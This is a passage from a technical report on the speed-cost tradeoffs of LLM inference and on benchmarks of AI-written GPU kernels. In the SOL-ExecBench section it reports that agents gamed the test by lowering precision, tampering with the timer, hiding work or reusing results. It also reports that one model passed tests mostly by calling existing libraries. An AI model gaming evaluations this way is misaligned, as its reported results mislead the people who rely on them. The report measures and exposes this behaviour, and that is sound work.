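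The limit depends heavily on the delay, and estimates of the delay vary widely. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives 30 microseconds for an all-reduce on a standard server with eight H100s, even if the chips exchange only one byte. That figure is for one of NVIDIA's communication protocols, and Erdil uses 6.8 microseconds for a faster one. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) calculates that fast decoding leaves only about 4–10 microseconds for each exchange. In its example, one token's data is about 33 KB, so the fixed delay matters more than the bandwidth of the links.

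In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) model hypothetical chips with faster connections. They assume 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and delays of 0.2 microseconds in small groups of chips and 1.5 in large ones. Llama 3 70B then reaches 486 tokens per second on 8 chips, 1,200 on 32 and 2,100 on 128. Sixteen times as many chips give a little over four times the speed, even with delays far shorter than those Erdil assumes. Raising memory bandwidth also has diminishing returns. The first doubling or two helps a great deal, but after that the delays take up most of the time.

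Splitting a model can also make tokens cheaper, because it frees memory for more users. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, so the weights take up only a ninth of it. With the same 10-microsecond delay and 4,000 tokens of context per user, the provider can choose among settings like these:

| Tokens/s for each user | Users at once on 8 H100s | Cost per million tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 322 | $0.28 |
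| 100 | 118 | $0.38 |
| 200 | 16 | $1.39 |
| 230 | 2 | $9.66 |

Every setup in the table is faster than the single H100 serving seven users, and the first three are also cheaper, so the single chip is not on the Pareto frontier. Along the frontier, the first doubling of speed raises the cost per token by about a third, and the second multiplies it by 3.7. The last 15% of speed multiplies it by another seven, because the chips then spend nearly all their reading time on the weights and have almost none left for users' caches.

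### Erdil's model of the frontier

These calculations leave out a lot, including how delays grow with the number of chips. Erdil, who wrote the paper at the research organisation Epoch AI, set out to build an equivalent of the roofline for a whole model running on many GPUs.

The paper starts with a puzzle from earlier work by Jacob Steinhardt. Engineers can split a matrix multiplication along three dimensions. If they use eight times as many GPUs and halve the work along each dimension, the total memory and network traffic only doubles. The multiplication should then run four times as fast at twice the cost, and they could repeat the split indefinitely. The puzzle is why nobody serves language models at enormous speeds this way.

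Erdil's answer is the delay in each exchange. In a simplified version of the model, there are four exchanges per layer, and each takes about 2 × (√*N* − 1) microseconds. As *N* rises, the reading time falls and the delays grow, so some number of GPUs is fastest even if money doesn't matter:

*N*\* = (time to read the weights on one GPU ÷ (*L* × 4 × 1 µs))^(2/3)

For the 8-bit, 70-billion-parameter model, this gives (20.9/0.32)^(2/3), or about 16 H100s, and a top speed of about 310 tokens per second. With 64 H100s the speed would fall to about 210.

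In the simplified model, the shortest time per token falls only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth reduces the time by about 20%. The simplified model also implies that speed falls roughly with the square root of a language model's size. Google's published results for its PaLM models fit this second rule well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. The largest is 67 times the size of the smallest and took 8 times as long, which is close to the square root of 67.

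The full model adds the KV cache, limited network bandwidth and a 4-microsecond delay for starting each kernel. It also assumes GPUs sustain only 70% of their peak arithmetic and 75% of their peak bandwidth. A program then tries many batch sizes, numbers of GPUs and ways of dividing the work, and keeps the settings on the Pareto frontier.

Network bandwidth makes the frontier between speed and cost so wide. In the simplified model, the fastest setting costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. But the amount of data the chips have to exchange grows with the number of users in the batch, so a provider must use smaller batches to go fast. Each pass over the weights then serves fewer users than it could.

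The table shows some of Erdil's results for H100s and short prompts. They include the gain from speculative decoding, which checks several guessed tokens at once.

| Model (8-bit weights) | Top speed (tokens/s) | GPUs for top speed | Efficient speed (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens | GPUs | Users at once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 24 | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 48 | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
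| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 14 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |

The "efficient" settings depend on how much customers will pay for speed. Erdil assumes that a token's value rises with a power of its speed, and finds that a power of about 3 best matches market data from 2024. The settings in the table lean towards fast service because they use a power of 4, which means a customer would pay up to 16 times as much for twice the speed.

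Erdil did not fit the model to market data, but its predictions came close. In 2024, the fastest provider using NVIDIA GPUs served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second, within a factor of two of even the simplified version's prediction. This was slightly beyond the full model's frontier for ordinary decoding. Erdil concludes that the provider was probably using speculative decoding or something similar, though faster communication software could also explain the speed.

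### Measured frontiers in 2026

Measurements on newer chips show the same tradeoff. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that tests many combinations of chips, software and batch sizes. Patel and colleagues report that serving DeepSeek R1 with 4-bit weights on NVIDIA's B200 costs about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second for each user, and about $4 at 125. Generating tokens 2.5 times as fast for each user therefore takes about seven times as much GPU time per token. In a later test in August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* found that raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

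Some companies now sell different points on this curve. Early in 2026, Anthropic launched a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 at up to six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Fast mode*, the model is the same and only its setup differs. By November, Anthropic was charging twice the normal price for a fast mode on Fable 5.2 that ran at up to 2.5 times the normal speed. The extra cost of speed may have fallen, but a price also includes a profit margin, so the smaller premium is weak evidence about the hardware.

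At the fast end of the curve, GPUs run far below the speed that memory bandwidth allows. SemiAnalysis calculates that a server with eight B200s, running the Chinese model GLM-5 at 4-bit precision, could generate about 3,000 tokens per second for a single user. The best result with conventional software was 256 tokens per second. The GPUs lose most of the time starting and stopping thousands of separate kernels and waiting for data to begin arriving from memory.

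Better kernels can remove some of the delay that Erdil's model treats as unavoidable. A program called TileRT turns the whole decode phase into one kernel that stays on the GPU, and overlaps calculation, memory reads and communication within it. On the eight B200s, it generated 494 tokens per second with 8-bit weights, against 136 for the best conventional software at that precision. However, TileRT can serve only one user per server at a time, which makes this speed expensive, and its developers must do substantial work for each new type of model.

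### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding puts the idle arithmetic to use for a single user. A small, fast "draft" model guesses the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, as it does when processing a prompt, so it reads its weights only once. It accepts or rejects each guess at random, with odds that depend on the probabilities the two models assigned to that token. At the first rejection, it replaces that token and discards the guesses after it. Apart from rounding differences, this procedure gives the output the same probabilities as if the large model had generated every token itself.

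If the large model accepts each guess with probability *α*, the draft model makes *k* guesses, and each guess takes a fraction *c* of the time of a large-model pass, the expected speedup is

(1 − *α*^(*k*+1)) / ((1 − *α*)(*kc* + 1)).

Liu and colleagues tested this in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. With Llama 3 70B and a 1-billion-parameter draft model, 75% of guesses on school mathematics problems were right, and each guess took about 12.5% as long as a pass of the large model. The formula gives a speedup of 2.0 for three guesses. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model, 81% of guesses were right, but each took an estimated 37.5% as long as a pass of the larger model, so the formula gives a speedup of only 1.4.

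The formula assumes that checking several tokens takes no longer than generating one. On the single H100, checking four tokens takes 0.28 milliseconds of arithmetic, which the chip can do during the 21 milliseconds it spends reading the weights. But batching uses the same spare arithmetic capacity. With three guesses per user, each pass handles four tokens for every user, so the chip reaches its arithmetic limit at about 74 users instead of 295 (again ignoring the KV cache). Beyond that number, checking wrong guesses takes time away from useful work.

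In the vLLM tests, the gain from guessing shrank as more requests ran at once. For Llama 3.1 8B, one method made decoding 1.73 times as fast with one request and 1.21 times as fast with 128. More guesses helped only when few requests ran together. Checking 21 guesses per pass, arranged as a tree of alternatives, made Qwen3-8B 1.85 times as fast with one request, but with 64 requests it was slower than not guessing.

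There is also a limit to how much better guessing could speed up decoding. Liu and colleagues simulated a perfect predictor, which always identifies which of two guessing methods will do better and how many of that method's tokens the large model will accept. Even with this predictor, decoding was at most 4.9 times as fast. A better draft model could raise this figure, but the more closely it matches the large model, the less reason there is to run the large one.

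A moderate gain in speed can save a lot of money where cost rises steeply with speed. Patel and colleagues found that when DeepSeek R1 runs on NVIDIA's GB300 at 150 tokens per second per user, a version of speculative decoding in which the model guesses its own future tokens cuts the cost from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. The guessing lets the provider reach that speed with a much larger batch, which probably accounts for most of the saving, since guessing alone can't make a chip 21 times as productive.

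### When a slow answer is expensive

A short chat reply usually only needs to be generated faster than a person can read. Speed matters more for long reasoning, because each step depends on the ones before it. A chain of 100,000 tokens takes 35 minutes at 48 tokens per second and less than three and a half minutes at 494. Batching lets the provider run more such chains at the same time, but it can't shorten any of them.

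Speed also matters for research agents because expensive equipment may sit idle while they write. Suppose an agent writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and code between experiments, and each experiment takes five minutes on a group of GPUs reserved for it. At 50 tokens per second, one round takes 700 seconds, and the GPUs are idle for 57% of that time. At 125 tokens per second, a round takes 460 seconds, and the GPUs are idle for 35% of it. In line with Amdahl's law, a model that is 2.5 times as fast makes the research only 1.5 times as fast.

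Whether the faster setting is worth its price depends on the cost of the equipment that sits idle while the model runs. Patel and colleagues give the example of agents that use a $3.3 million rack of GPUs as a tool. If a slower model makes the company need 2.5 times as many racks, it spends about $5 million more on hardware, far more than it saves on tokens. This is the extreme case, since it assumes the whole job slows down as much as the model does. The Decoder reported that Anthropic recommended the standard mode for long autonomous runs in which nothing expensive is waiting.

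A laboratory can also run many agents in parallel at the cheap end of the frontier. Anthropic has had Fable 5.2 coordinate more than a thousand subagents on one piece of engineering work. Ten agents that each write 10,000 tokens at 48 tokens per second take about as long as one agent that writes 100,000 tokens at 494 tokens per second, and cost much less, but only if each can start without waiting for another's results.

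## How close to the hardware limit do AI-written kernels come?

In November 2026, the leading AI system on NVIDIA's benchmark SOL-ExecBench wrote kernels that took about 2.5 to 4 times the minimum time the hardware allows. Announcements about AI-written kernels usually report the speedup over some existing program instead. That speedup depends on how slow the existing program was, so it can't show how much faster the kernels could still get.

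Suppose one agent cuts a kernel's running time from 1,000 microseconds to 100, a tenfold speedup, and another cuts a different kernel's time from 30 to 20, a 1.5-fold speedup. If the speed-of-light bounds are 10 and 18 microseconds, the first kernel could still run up to ten times as fast, while the second could run at most 11% faster.

Early benchmarks measured only the speedup. Many researchers use *KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, to test whether language models can write kernels. It compares each new kernel with a reference program in PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models. PyTorch usually runs each operation as a separate kernel, so an agent can beat it comfortably just by fusing a few operations.

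Lin and colleagues compared speedup over PyTorch with distance from the speed-of-light bound for a large set of agent-written programs. They found almost no correlation (r = 0.10), and a program could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the bound. They also report that programs with a 3× speedup had closed anywhere from under 20% to over 80% of the gap between PyTorch's time and the bound. The lower figure is odd, because a 3× speedup removes two-thirds of PyTorch's running time and so must close at least two-thirds of the gap. The low values may come from averaging over several input sizes.

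### A benchmark built on the speed-of-light bound

To make SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues had a language model extract 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 AI models for text, images, speech and video. They turned a varied sample of these into problems, which people and language models reviewed. NVIDIA published the benchmark in March 2026 with 235 problems for its B200 chip. Of these, 94 involve a single operation, 82 combine several, and 33 use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. The other 26 come from FlashInfer-Bench, an earlier benchmark based on real inference traffic. Most problems have 16 input sizes, so a kernel that is fast at only one size scores poorly.

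A tool called SOLAR calculates the bound for each problem. It runs the PyTorch program, records every operation and the shapes of the matrices, and translates the operations into a standard notation that lists all their dimensions. If SOLAR has no translation for an operation, a language model writes one, and SOLAR checks that it gives the same output as the original. SOLAR then uses the dimensions to count the FLOPs and the bytes that a fully fused kernel would have to move, and applies the roofline formula.

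One problem multiplies two matrices from the attention step of a small language model and adds a third matrix to the result. A fused kernel has to move about 126 MB, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at the B200's 8 TB/s. It also performs about 54 billion FLOPs, or 427 per byte moved. The arithmetic takes longer than the memory traffic, so it sets SOLAR's bound of 0.06 milliseconds.

*SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that can also analyse programs written with other libraries. It uses the language model to translate the program but not to estimate the bound. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for bounds directly, it was right on 83% of 270 KernelBench problems but on only 38% of those covering a complete model architecture. Of its 46 wrong answers, 20 were off by more than a factor of ten.

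SOLAR's bound also depends on how it counts bytes. In an example with two matrix multiplications on an H100, the bound is 1.00 microseconds if they run as separate kernels and 0.82 if one kernel does both. Accounting for the limited size of on-chip memory, by contrast, raised the minimum time by a factor of 2.06 in Huang and colleagues' tests, and by up to ten in some cases. A kernel that takes twice as long as a simple bound may therefore have little room for improvement.

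### What a score means

SOL-ExecBench turns the running time into a score between 0 and 1:

S = 1 / (1 + (T_k − T_sol) / (T_b − T_sol))

Here *T_k* is the kernel's time, *T_sol* is the speed-of-light bound, and *T_b* is the time of a baseline program. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline, 1 if it reaches the bound, and 0 if it gives wrong answers.

If the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a score of 0.732 means a time of about 68 microseconds. The kernel could then become at most about 1.37 times as fast. If the baseline is further from the bound, the same score leaves room for a much larger speedup.

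| Bound (µs) | Baseline (µs) | Time at a score of 0.732 (µs) | Further speedup possible |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 100 | 68 | 1.37× |
| 50 | 500 | 215 | 4.3× |
| 50 | 1,900 | 727 | 14.5× |

In each row, the kernel has closed 63% of the gap between the baseline's runtime and the bound. When that gap is large, the remaining 37% can still be many times the bound. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how good the baseline was.

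### NVIDIA's own agents

The score of 0.732 was the median for agents that NVIDIA ran on all 235 problems. Several agents worked on each problem in rounds, and each new group could build on the best programs so far. The agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, which give much less control over the chip than CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. The median was 0.69 for single operations, 0.76 for combined operations and for low-precision problems, and 0.79 for the FlashInfer problems.

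The baseline for these scores was the original PyTorch program. NVIDIA then made the agents' best solutions the new baseline for the public leaderboard. In the example above, the kernel that took 68 microseconds and scored 0.732 would now score 0.5, and a kernel would have to run in about 57 microseconds to score 0.732. The March median and the later leaderboard scores are therefore on different scales. NVIDIA may replace the baseline again to keep the benchmark difficult.

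NVIDIA's checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for gaming the test. The most common method was to calculate at a lower precision than the problem required (6.4% of all submissions). Others tampered with the timer (3.3%), hid work from it (2.5%) or reused earlier results (1.6%). The speed-of-light bound can expose only the most extreme cases, because a kernel that skips half its work may still take longer than the bound.

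Undetected gaming can greatly inflate reported results. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* that speedups in their tests would have looked up to 1.9 times as large without checks for gaming. Even simple tricks can inflate results. Li and colleagues at Databricks had to discard speedups that came from unequal comparisons, such as one in which a kernel reused compiled code from an earlier attempt.

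### Progress on the benchmark during 2026

Outside teams soon beat NVIDIA's baseline. In April, Cursor reported a 38% speedup from a group of agents that worked on all 235 problems with 27 B200s. *WarpSpeed Just Beat Cursor* (2026), a company post from May, reported an average speedup of 2.24× over the benchmark's optimised baselines after one day of search. By 11 November, Amazon's CompoundingKernel had reached 4.40×, according to Qu, Dumoulin and colleagues. That is a geometric mean over 209 problems, excluding the FlashInfer set, so it is only roughly comparable with the earlier averages.

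CompoundingKernel keeps a database of every correct kernel it has found for a problem. A language model reads the database, either selects a kernel to improve or starts a new design, and gives each worker agent one idea to try. The worker edits the code, compiles it and times it on a B200, and separate programs check the result. All the agents used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and more than a thousand ran at once.

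The next table compares CompoundingKernel's speedups with the speedups possible at the speed-of-light bound, both relative to the current leaderboard baseline. NVIDIA's site timed the kernels. Dividing the speedup at the bound by CompoundingKernel's speedup gives the rough gain that is still possible.

| Problem set | Problems | Score | Speedup over baseline | Speedup at the bound | Further speedup possible |
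|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single operations | 94 | 0.823 | 4.04× | about 10× | about 2.5× |
| Combined operations | 82 | 0.819 | 3.62× | about 10× | about 2.8× |
| Low precision | 33 | 0.910 | 9.19× | about 38× | about 4.1× |

The low-precision kernels have the highest score but also the most room for improvement, because the baseline for those problems is far from the bound. For most of the run, CompoundingKernel's agents tried to maximise the speedup instead of the score, because the score barely changes once a kernel is much faster than the baseline. Late in the run, the system ranked kernels by its own calculation of the score.

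On the two larger sets, the average speed could at least double before reaching the bound, but it could not quadruple. The real room for improvement is probably smaller, because the bound assumes perfect use of the chip. If SOL-ExecBench's simple bounds are as optimistic as the ones Huang and colleagues tested, a good part of the apparent gap could be impossible to close. CompoundingKernel had the best average on each set but ranked first on only 89 of the 209 problems, so choosing any team's fastest kernel for each problem would bring the average closer to the limit.

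CompoundingKernel's speedups varied widely between problems. It ran at least ten times as fast as the baseline on 39 problems, and 1,062 times as fast on one, but it remained slower than the baseline on two. On one of those two, L1-030, it reached 0.96 times the baseline's speed. *KernelArc* (2026) reports that in August a group of agents using the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.546 on that problem, slightly better than the baseline. If NVIDIA did not change the baseline between the two results, the weaker model produced the better kernel.

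The reported speedup still depends considerably on the baseline. Qu and colleagues also compared the kernels with the output of PyTorch's automatic compiler. On Amazon's own chips, which ran at a higher clock speed than those at NVIDIA's test site, the kernels were 11.2 times as fast as that output. Against the official baseline, their speedup was only 4.47×. The weaker baseline multiplied the speedup by about 2.1, and the higher clock speed multiplied it by about 1.2.

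### The rate of reliable measurements

Early in CompoundingKernel's run, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time. Each agent reserved a GPU for its whole test, including while its code compiled on a CPU. More agents would probably have made the queue longer without producing more results.

The team moved compilation out of the reserved time, shortened the start-up and made some checks optional. On the same GPUs and with the same number of agent slots, the system then evaluated 3.6 times as many kernels per hour, though other improvements between the two measurements may have contributed. Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements limits the search more than the number of agents does, but they have not tested this by varying the number of agents.

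A 24-hour comparison of two search methods supports the conclusion. One used a language model to choose the next idea, and the other used a fixed formula to choose which kernel to improve. The language model's search found the better kernel on 35 of 38 problems, but it made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. After an equal number of attempts, it was ahead on only 15 problems. Its individual choices were no better than the formula's, and it won because it kept the workers busy.

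Li and colleagues had the same experience with Proteus, the kernel-writing system they built at Databricks. Agents could write drafts easily and in parallel, but each test had to run more than once, alone on a real GPU. Hari and colleagues timed one series of 40 attempts: the language model took 21% of the time, and compiling, running and profiling the code took the other 79%. By Amdahl's law, even a model that wrote code instantly would have made that search only 1.27 times as fast.

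Engineers can raise this limit, as the 3.6-fold gain shows, and they can buy more GPUs for testing. In Google's DuoDiscover, as Qu and colleagues summarise it, a group of agents instead improves kernels using substitute tests that take less GPU time than the full test. The system separately checks how well these substitutes predict the full test's result. This could allow many more attempts per GPU, but only while the substitutes remain accurate for kernels unlike those the system has already seen.

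Gains also shrink as a search continues. Across all 235 problems, the first 2% of CompoundingKernel's attempts produced 81% of its improvement in score. Part of the slowdown comes from the score itself, which rises more slowly as kernels become faster. Hard problems with little room left also took up many attempts, and late in the run the team moved agents to problems where its kernels were close behind first place. Even so, the slowdown shows that much of the effort can go into the last part of the gap.

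### When to stop searching

An agent can't tell from its measurements alone whether a kernel has stopped improving because it is near the hardware limit or because the agent has run out of ideas. The speed-of-light bound helps to distinguish these cases. A kernel at 90% of its bound can get at most 11% faster, so further attempts are unlikely to be worthwhile. One that has stopped improving at 20% may need a different design.

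Hari and colleagues built this into a search on 59 KernelBench problems. Their system first estimates the bound, then uses it to decide which ideas to try. It stops working on a problem when the kernel comes close to the bound or stops improving, which leaves more attempts for problems with more room to improve. This cut token use by 19% to 43% and kept at least 95% of the average speedup. In the best case, the system kept 96% of the speedup with 43% fewer tokens, which is 1.68 times as much speedup per token.

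Guidance based on the bound also raised the speed of kernels written by GPT-5-mini, a small model, from 1.27 to 1.56 times PyTorch's with the same number of attempts.

Stopping a search just because it has stalled is riskier. In one CompoundingKernel search, the best kernel was 9.71 times as fast as the baseline when an agent rewrote its attention step. The new version was only 1.52 times as fast as the baseline. The next agent raised that to 7.10×, and a third combined the result with a better kernel and reached 13.97×. The search eventually reached 27.36×, and 93% of the kernels it tried descended from the slow one. Overall, about a third of the final kernels had an ancestor at least 10% slower than the best kernel available at the time. In the *KernelArc* test on L1-030, a single agent stalled at a score of 0.441 before the group of agents reached 0.546.

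Fixing an unreliable kernel can also slow it down before later work makes it faster. CompoundingKernel's fastest early solution to one training problem ran at 5.73 times the baseline's speed and passed NVIDIA's test, but it gave inaccurate results for some other input sizes. The corrected version ran at 4.17×, and later agents built on it to reach 15.20×.

### Against kernels already in use

Companies gain from an AI-written kernel only if it is faster than the one they already use, which is often much faster than plain PyTorch. Li and colleagues at Databricks found that their kernels were 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best available in vLLM for parts of the 122-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5. Part of the gain came from specialising kernels for particular input sizes.

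Gains over a specialised library tend to be smaller. At the MLSys 2026 contest, teams tried to beat the speed of FlashInfer, a library of inference kernels. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* that their agents wrote one kernel 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's, without any hand-written CUDA code. On the same task, the best entry in the track where people could help the agents was 1.68 times as fast as FlashInfer's kernel.

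*FastKernels* (2026) lists another entry, Kernel Design Agents from MIT's HAN Lab, in the track for fully autonomous agents. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a fixed workflow in which agents define the task, plan, verify and profile their code, and draw on stored knowledge about kernels.

Yang and colleagues at Alibaba also built a benchmark, Atrex-Bench, from the company's inference traffic. It contains 30 operations in 440 sizes, recorded on clusters with more than 10,000 chips. It weights each operation by its share of chip time, because the top five account for about 64% of the total. For each operation, an agent scores the share of the roofline speed that its kernels reach, or zero if it never gets the operation right. The agent's final score is the weighted average across operations.

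The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored only 10.7%. On the typical operation, its kernels ran at 0.85 times the speed of those Alibaba already used, and Claude Opus 4.7's ran at 0.99 times. Agents did much worse on compute-bound operations, where arithmetic is the bottleneck and a kernel has to coordinate many arithmetic units. Claude Opus 4.7 typically reached less than 1% of the limit on these operations, compared with 21% on memory-bound ones.

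Some agents passed the correctness tests while writing little kernel code themselves. Kimi K2.6 solved 23 operations, but its own kernels performed most of the computation in only 10 of them, and it called existing library functions for the rest.

The test was hard because Yang and colleagues ran it mainly on an unnamed non-NVIDIA chip and required the agents to use FlyDSL, a programming language that hardly appears in the models' training data. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the same models could do in CUDA on a B200. The roofline may also overstate how fast these kernels can run. If GPT-5.5's typical kernel reaches 13% of the roofline and is only slightly slower than Alibaba's, then Alibaba's kernels probably reach around 15%. Either Alibaba's engineers could make them much faster, or many of these operations can't get near the roofline.

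Yang and colleagues gave agents a library of reference kernels and optimisation advice, and a way to discard old notes when a search stalled. In a small study, these tools raised one model's kernels from 28% to 42% of the roofline, and they overtook Alibaba's on both attention operations.

Newer models have done better. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 26 tasks from widely used software for training and serving AI models. Each model had 350 turns per task to write kernels for a B200 in Triton, a common language for GPU programming. The paper also measured expert-written kernels for the same tasks. The table shows speeds relative to Claude Fable 5's first correct kernel for each task, with a failed task counted as 0.5.

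| Kernels by | Speed without guidance | Speed with expert guidance |
|---|---:|---:|
| PyTorch reference | 0.056 | |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Human experts | 2.33 | |

On its own, GPT-6 Astra wrote kernels about 15% faster than the experts'. The same kernels were about 48 times as fast as PyTorch, which is another reason to distrust speedups over a weak baseline. They were twice as fast as those from GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model given the same number of turns, so a better model can help a lot even when measurements limit the search. Some of GPT-6 Astra's lead over the experts may come from specialisation, since the agents knew which input sizes the test would use and the experts wrote for general use.

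Written explanations of the experts' designs, without their code, brought Claude Opus 4.8's kernels almost level with the experts' and made those of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, 24% faster. Astra's unguided kernels therefore still lacked useful ideas that people already had.

D2K-Bench can't show how far agents' kernels are from the hardware limit, because it lets the agents change the algorithm. One task repeatedly updates a large rectangular matrix for a training method called Muon. An expert's version combines several updates using smaller square matrices, which cuts the number of multiplications involving the large matrix from ten to four. Some of the agents' kernels for this task ran faster than the speed-of-light bound for the original PyTorch program. They did not exceed the chip's real limits, because they performed a different computation. The SOL-ExecBench formula gave these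 kernels scores above 1 or even below 0, so Li and colleagues dropped that score.

Researchers have also started to test agents on larger parts of a model. In FeedBagel's *KernelBench-Mega* benchmark, an agent must fuse an entire block into one "megakernel". FeedBagel gives the example of a 19.35× speedup over optimised PyTorch in generating tokens. That figure does not show how much a provider would gain, because providers rarely serve models with PyTorch alone. Cohere (2026), an AI company that built a serving system around a megakernel, found that vLLM ran one of its models at 185 tokens per second on an H100, or 39% of a limit of about 470. Even a perfect megakernel could run that model only about 2.5 times as fast as vLLM did.

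The CompoundingKernel team plans to put its kernels into a complete serving system next. It expects a smaller gain there than on the individual kernels, because such systems already use well-tuned code.

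## How much faster could whole AI systems become on present and future chips?

Doubling the speed of a kernel rarely doubles the speed of the whole model, because the model also spends time on other work. The gain depends on how much of the total running time the kernel originally took up.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which gave the speedup of the ten-day research project, also applies to a model's running time. If one part takes up a share *f* of the total time *T* and becomes *s* times as fast, the total falls to (1 − *f*)*T* + *fT*/*s*. The speedup is the old time divided by the new one:

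speedup = *T* / ((1 − *f*)*T* + *fT*/*s*) = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*).

| Share of running time | Part 1.23× as fast | 2× | 10× | Part takes no time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1.01× | 1.03× | 1.05× | 1.05× |
| 50% | 1.10× | 1.33× | 1.82× | 2× |
| 90% | 1.20× | 1.82× | 5.26× | 10× |

The top row is close to the real case of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. An engineer supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator that scores each new version. The system keeps the best correct versions in a database and builds on them in later rounds.

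In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made a kernel used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. A kernel that is 23% faster takes 1/1.23 of its old time, a saving of 18.7%. If that saving cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken roughly 5% of the total. Even eliminating the kernel's running time would have made training less than 6% faster.

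A 1% saving on a $100 million training run is still worth $1 million. But a further 23% improvement to the same kernel would save less, because the kernel now takes up a smaller share of the total.

Agents can get around this by improving many parts. If parts that take shares *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on of the running time become *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on times as fast, the overall speedup is 1/(*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + …). For example, if twenty kernels each take 5% of the time and each becomes 23% faster, the whole system becomes 23% faster.

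AI systems spend some of their time on work outside the kernels. SemiAnalysis' *TensorRT-LLM* gives an example from software for serving models. A multi-turn agent resends its whole history with every turn, and a simple server converts all of it into tokens each time. Avoiding most of this repeated work cut the average conversion time from 185 to 11 milliseconds per turn. If the GPU's work took one second per turn, kernels that are twice as fast would speed up the turn by 1.73× with the slow conversion and 1.98× with the fast one.

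### From faster kernels to faster models

A kernel can run faster in its own test and still slow down the model. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrote one layer of an image-recognition model. The new kernel was much faster when tested alone, but the complete model became slower. In the separate test, the kernel had to load its input from main memory. In the model, the previous layer had just produced that input, so it was still in the cache, and the new kernel lost its advantage.

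Other faults appeared only in the complete model. A kernel that reads past the end of its data may pass when tested alone because the neighbouring memory happens to be accessible, then crash inside the model. A kernel written for prefill may not help with decode.

Zeng and colleagues built a system, also called LLM4LLM, to avoid these problems. It measures where a model spends its time, has an agent rewrite the slowest parts, and keeps a new version only if the whole model still gives correct results and runs faster. All ten language models they tested ran faster, with average speedups of 3.91× on an A100 and 6.98× on an H100.

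The averages combine two very different kinds of model. Four were transformers, the attention-based design behind most leading language models. The other six, from the Mamba and RecurrentGemma families, rely mainly on a running summary of the text.

| Models | Average speedup on A100 | Average speedup on H100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four transformers | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| Six other models | 5.8× | 13.7× |

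These speedups are relative to plain PyTorch, a weak baseline. LLM4LLM's attention kernels were competitive with expert-written ones in some settings and slower in others. Zeng and colleagues also tested only single GPUs and did not include continuous batching, in which a server keeps adding new requests to those it is already processing. A provider that already uses vLLM or similar software should therefore expect a much smaller gain than 2.5×.

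*Avatar V* (2026) describes a video-generation system that its engineers optimised to run in a third of the time the unoptimised version took, and in 33% less time than the version from PyTorch's automatic compiler. The compiler alone therefore made the system about twice as fast, and the engineers' further work made it 1.5 times as fast as the compiled version. That work included kernels written by language models, faster communication between GPUs, and tuning to stop slower GPUs from holding up the others. The engineers chose which operations to fuse before the models wrote any kernels.

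### The Together Compiler

In November 2026, Together AI, a company that runs open models for customers, introduced a system in which agents optimise the whole inference engine. Together AI's *Together Compiler* reports up to 3.7 times the throughput after less than 24 hours of optimisation. Cross (2026), in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, specifies that throughput was measured in tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X chip. Engineers must approve every change before customers' requests run on the new code.

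The 3.7× gain is the best result, and it may partly reflect earlier software that used the chip poorly, since developers have generally spent less effort on AMD's chips than on NVIDIA's. Together AI reported a smaller lead over strong competitors in *Benchmarking inference at scale* (2026), where its inference engine produced 31% more tokens per second than the next fastest open-source engine on the same hardware.

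Large gains are also possible soon after a new model comes out, when the software that runs it has had little tuning. NVIDIA reports that software improvements cut the cost of tokens from the DeepSeek V4 model to as little as a fifth on its Blackwell chips. Gains of that size can't continue for long, since each one brings the software closer to the hardware limit.

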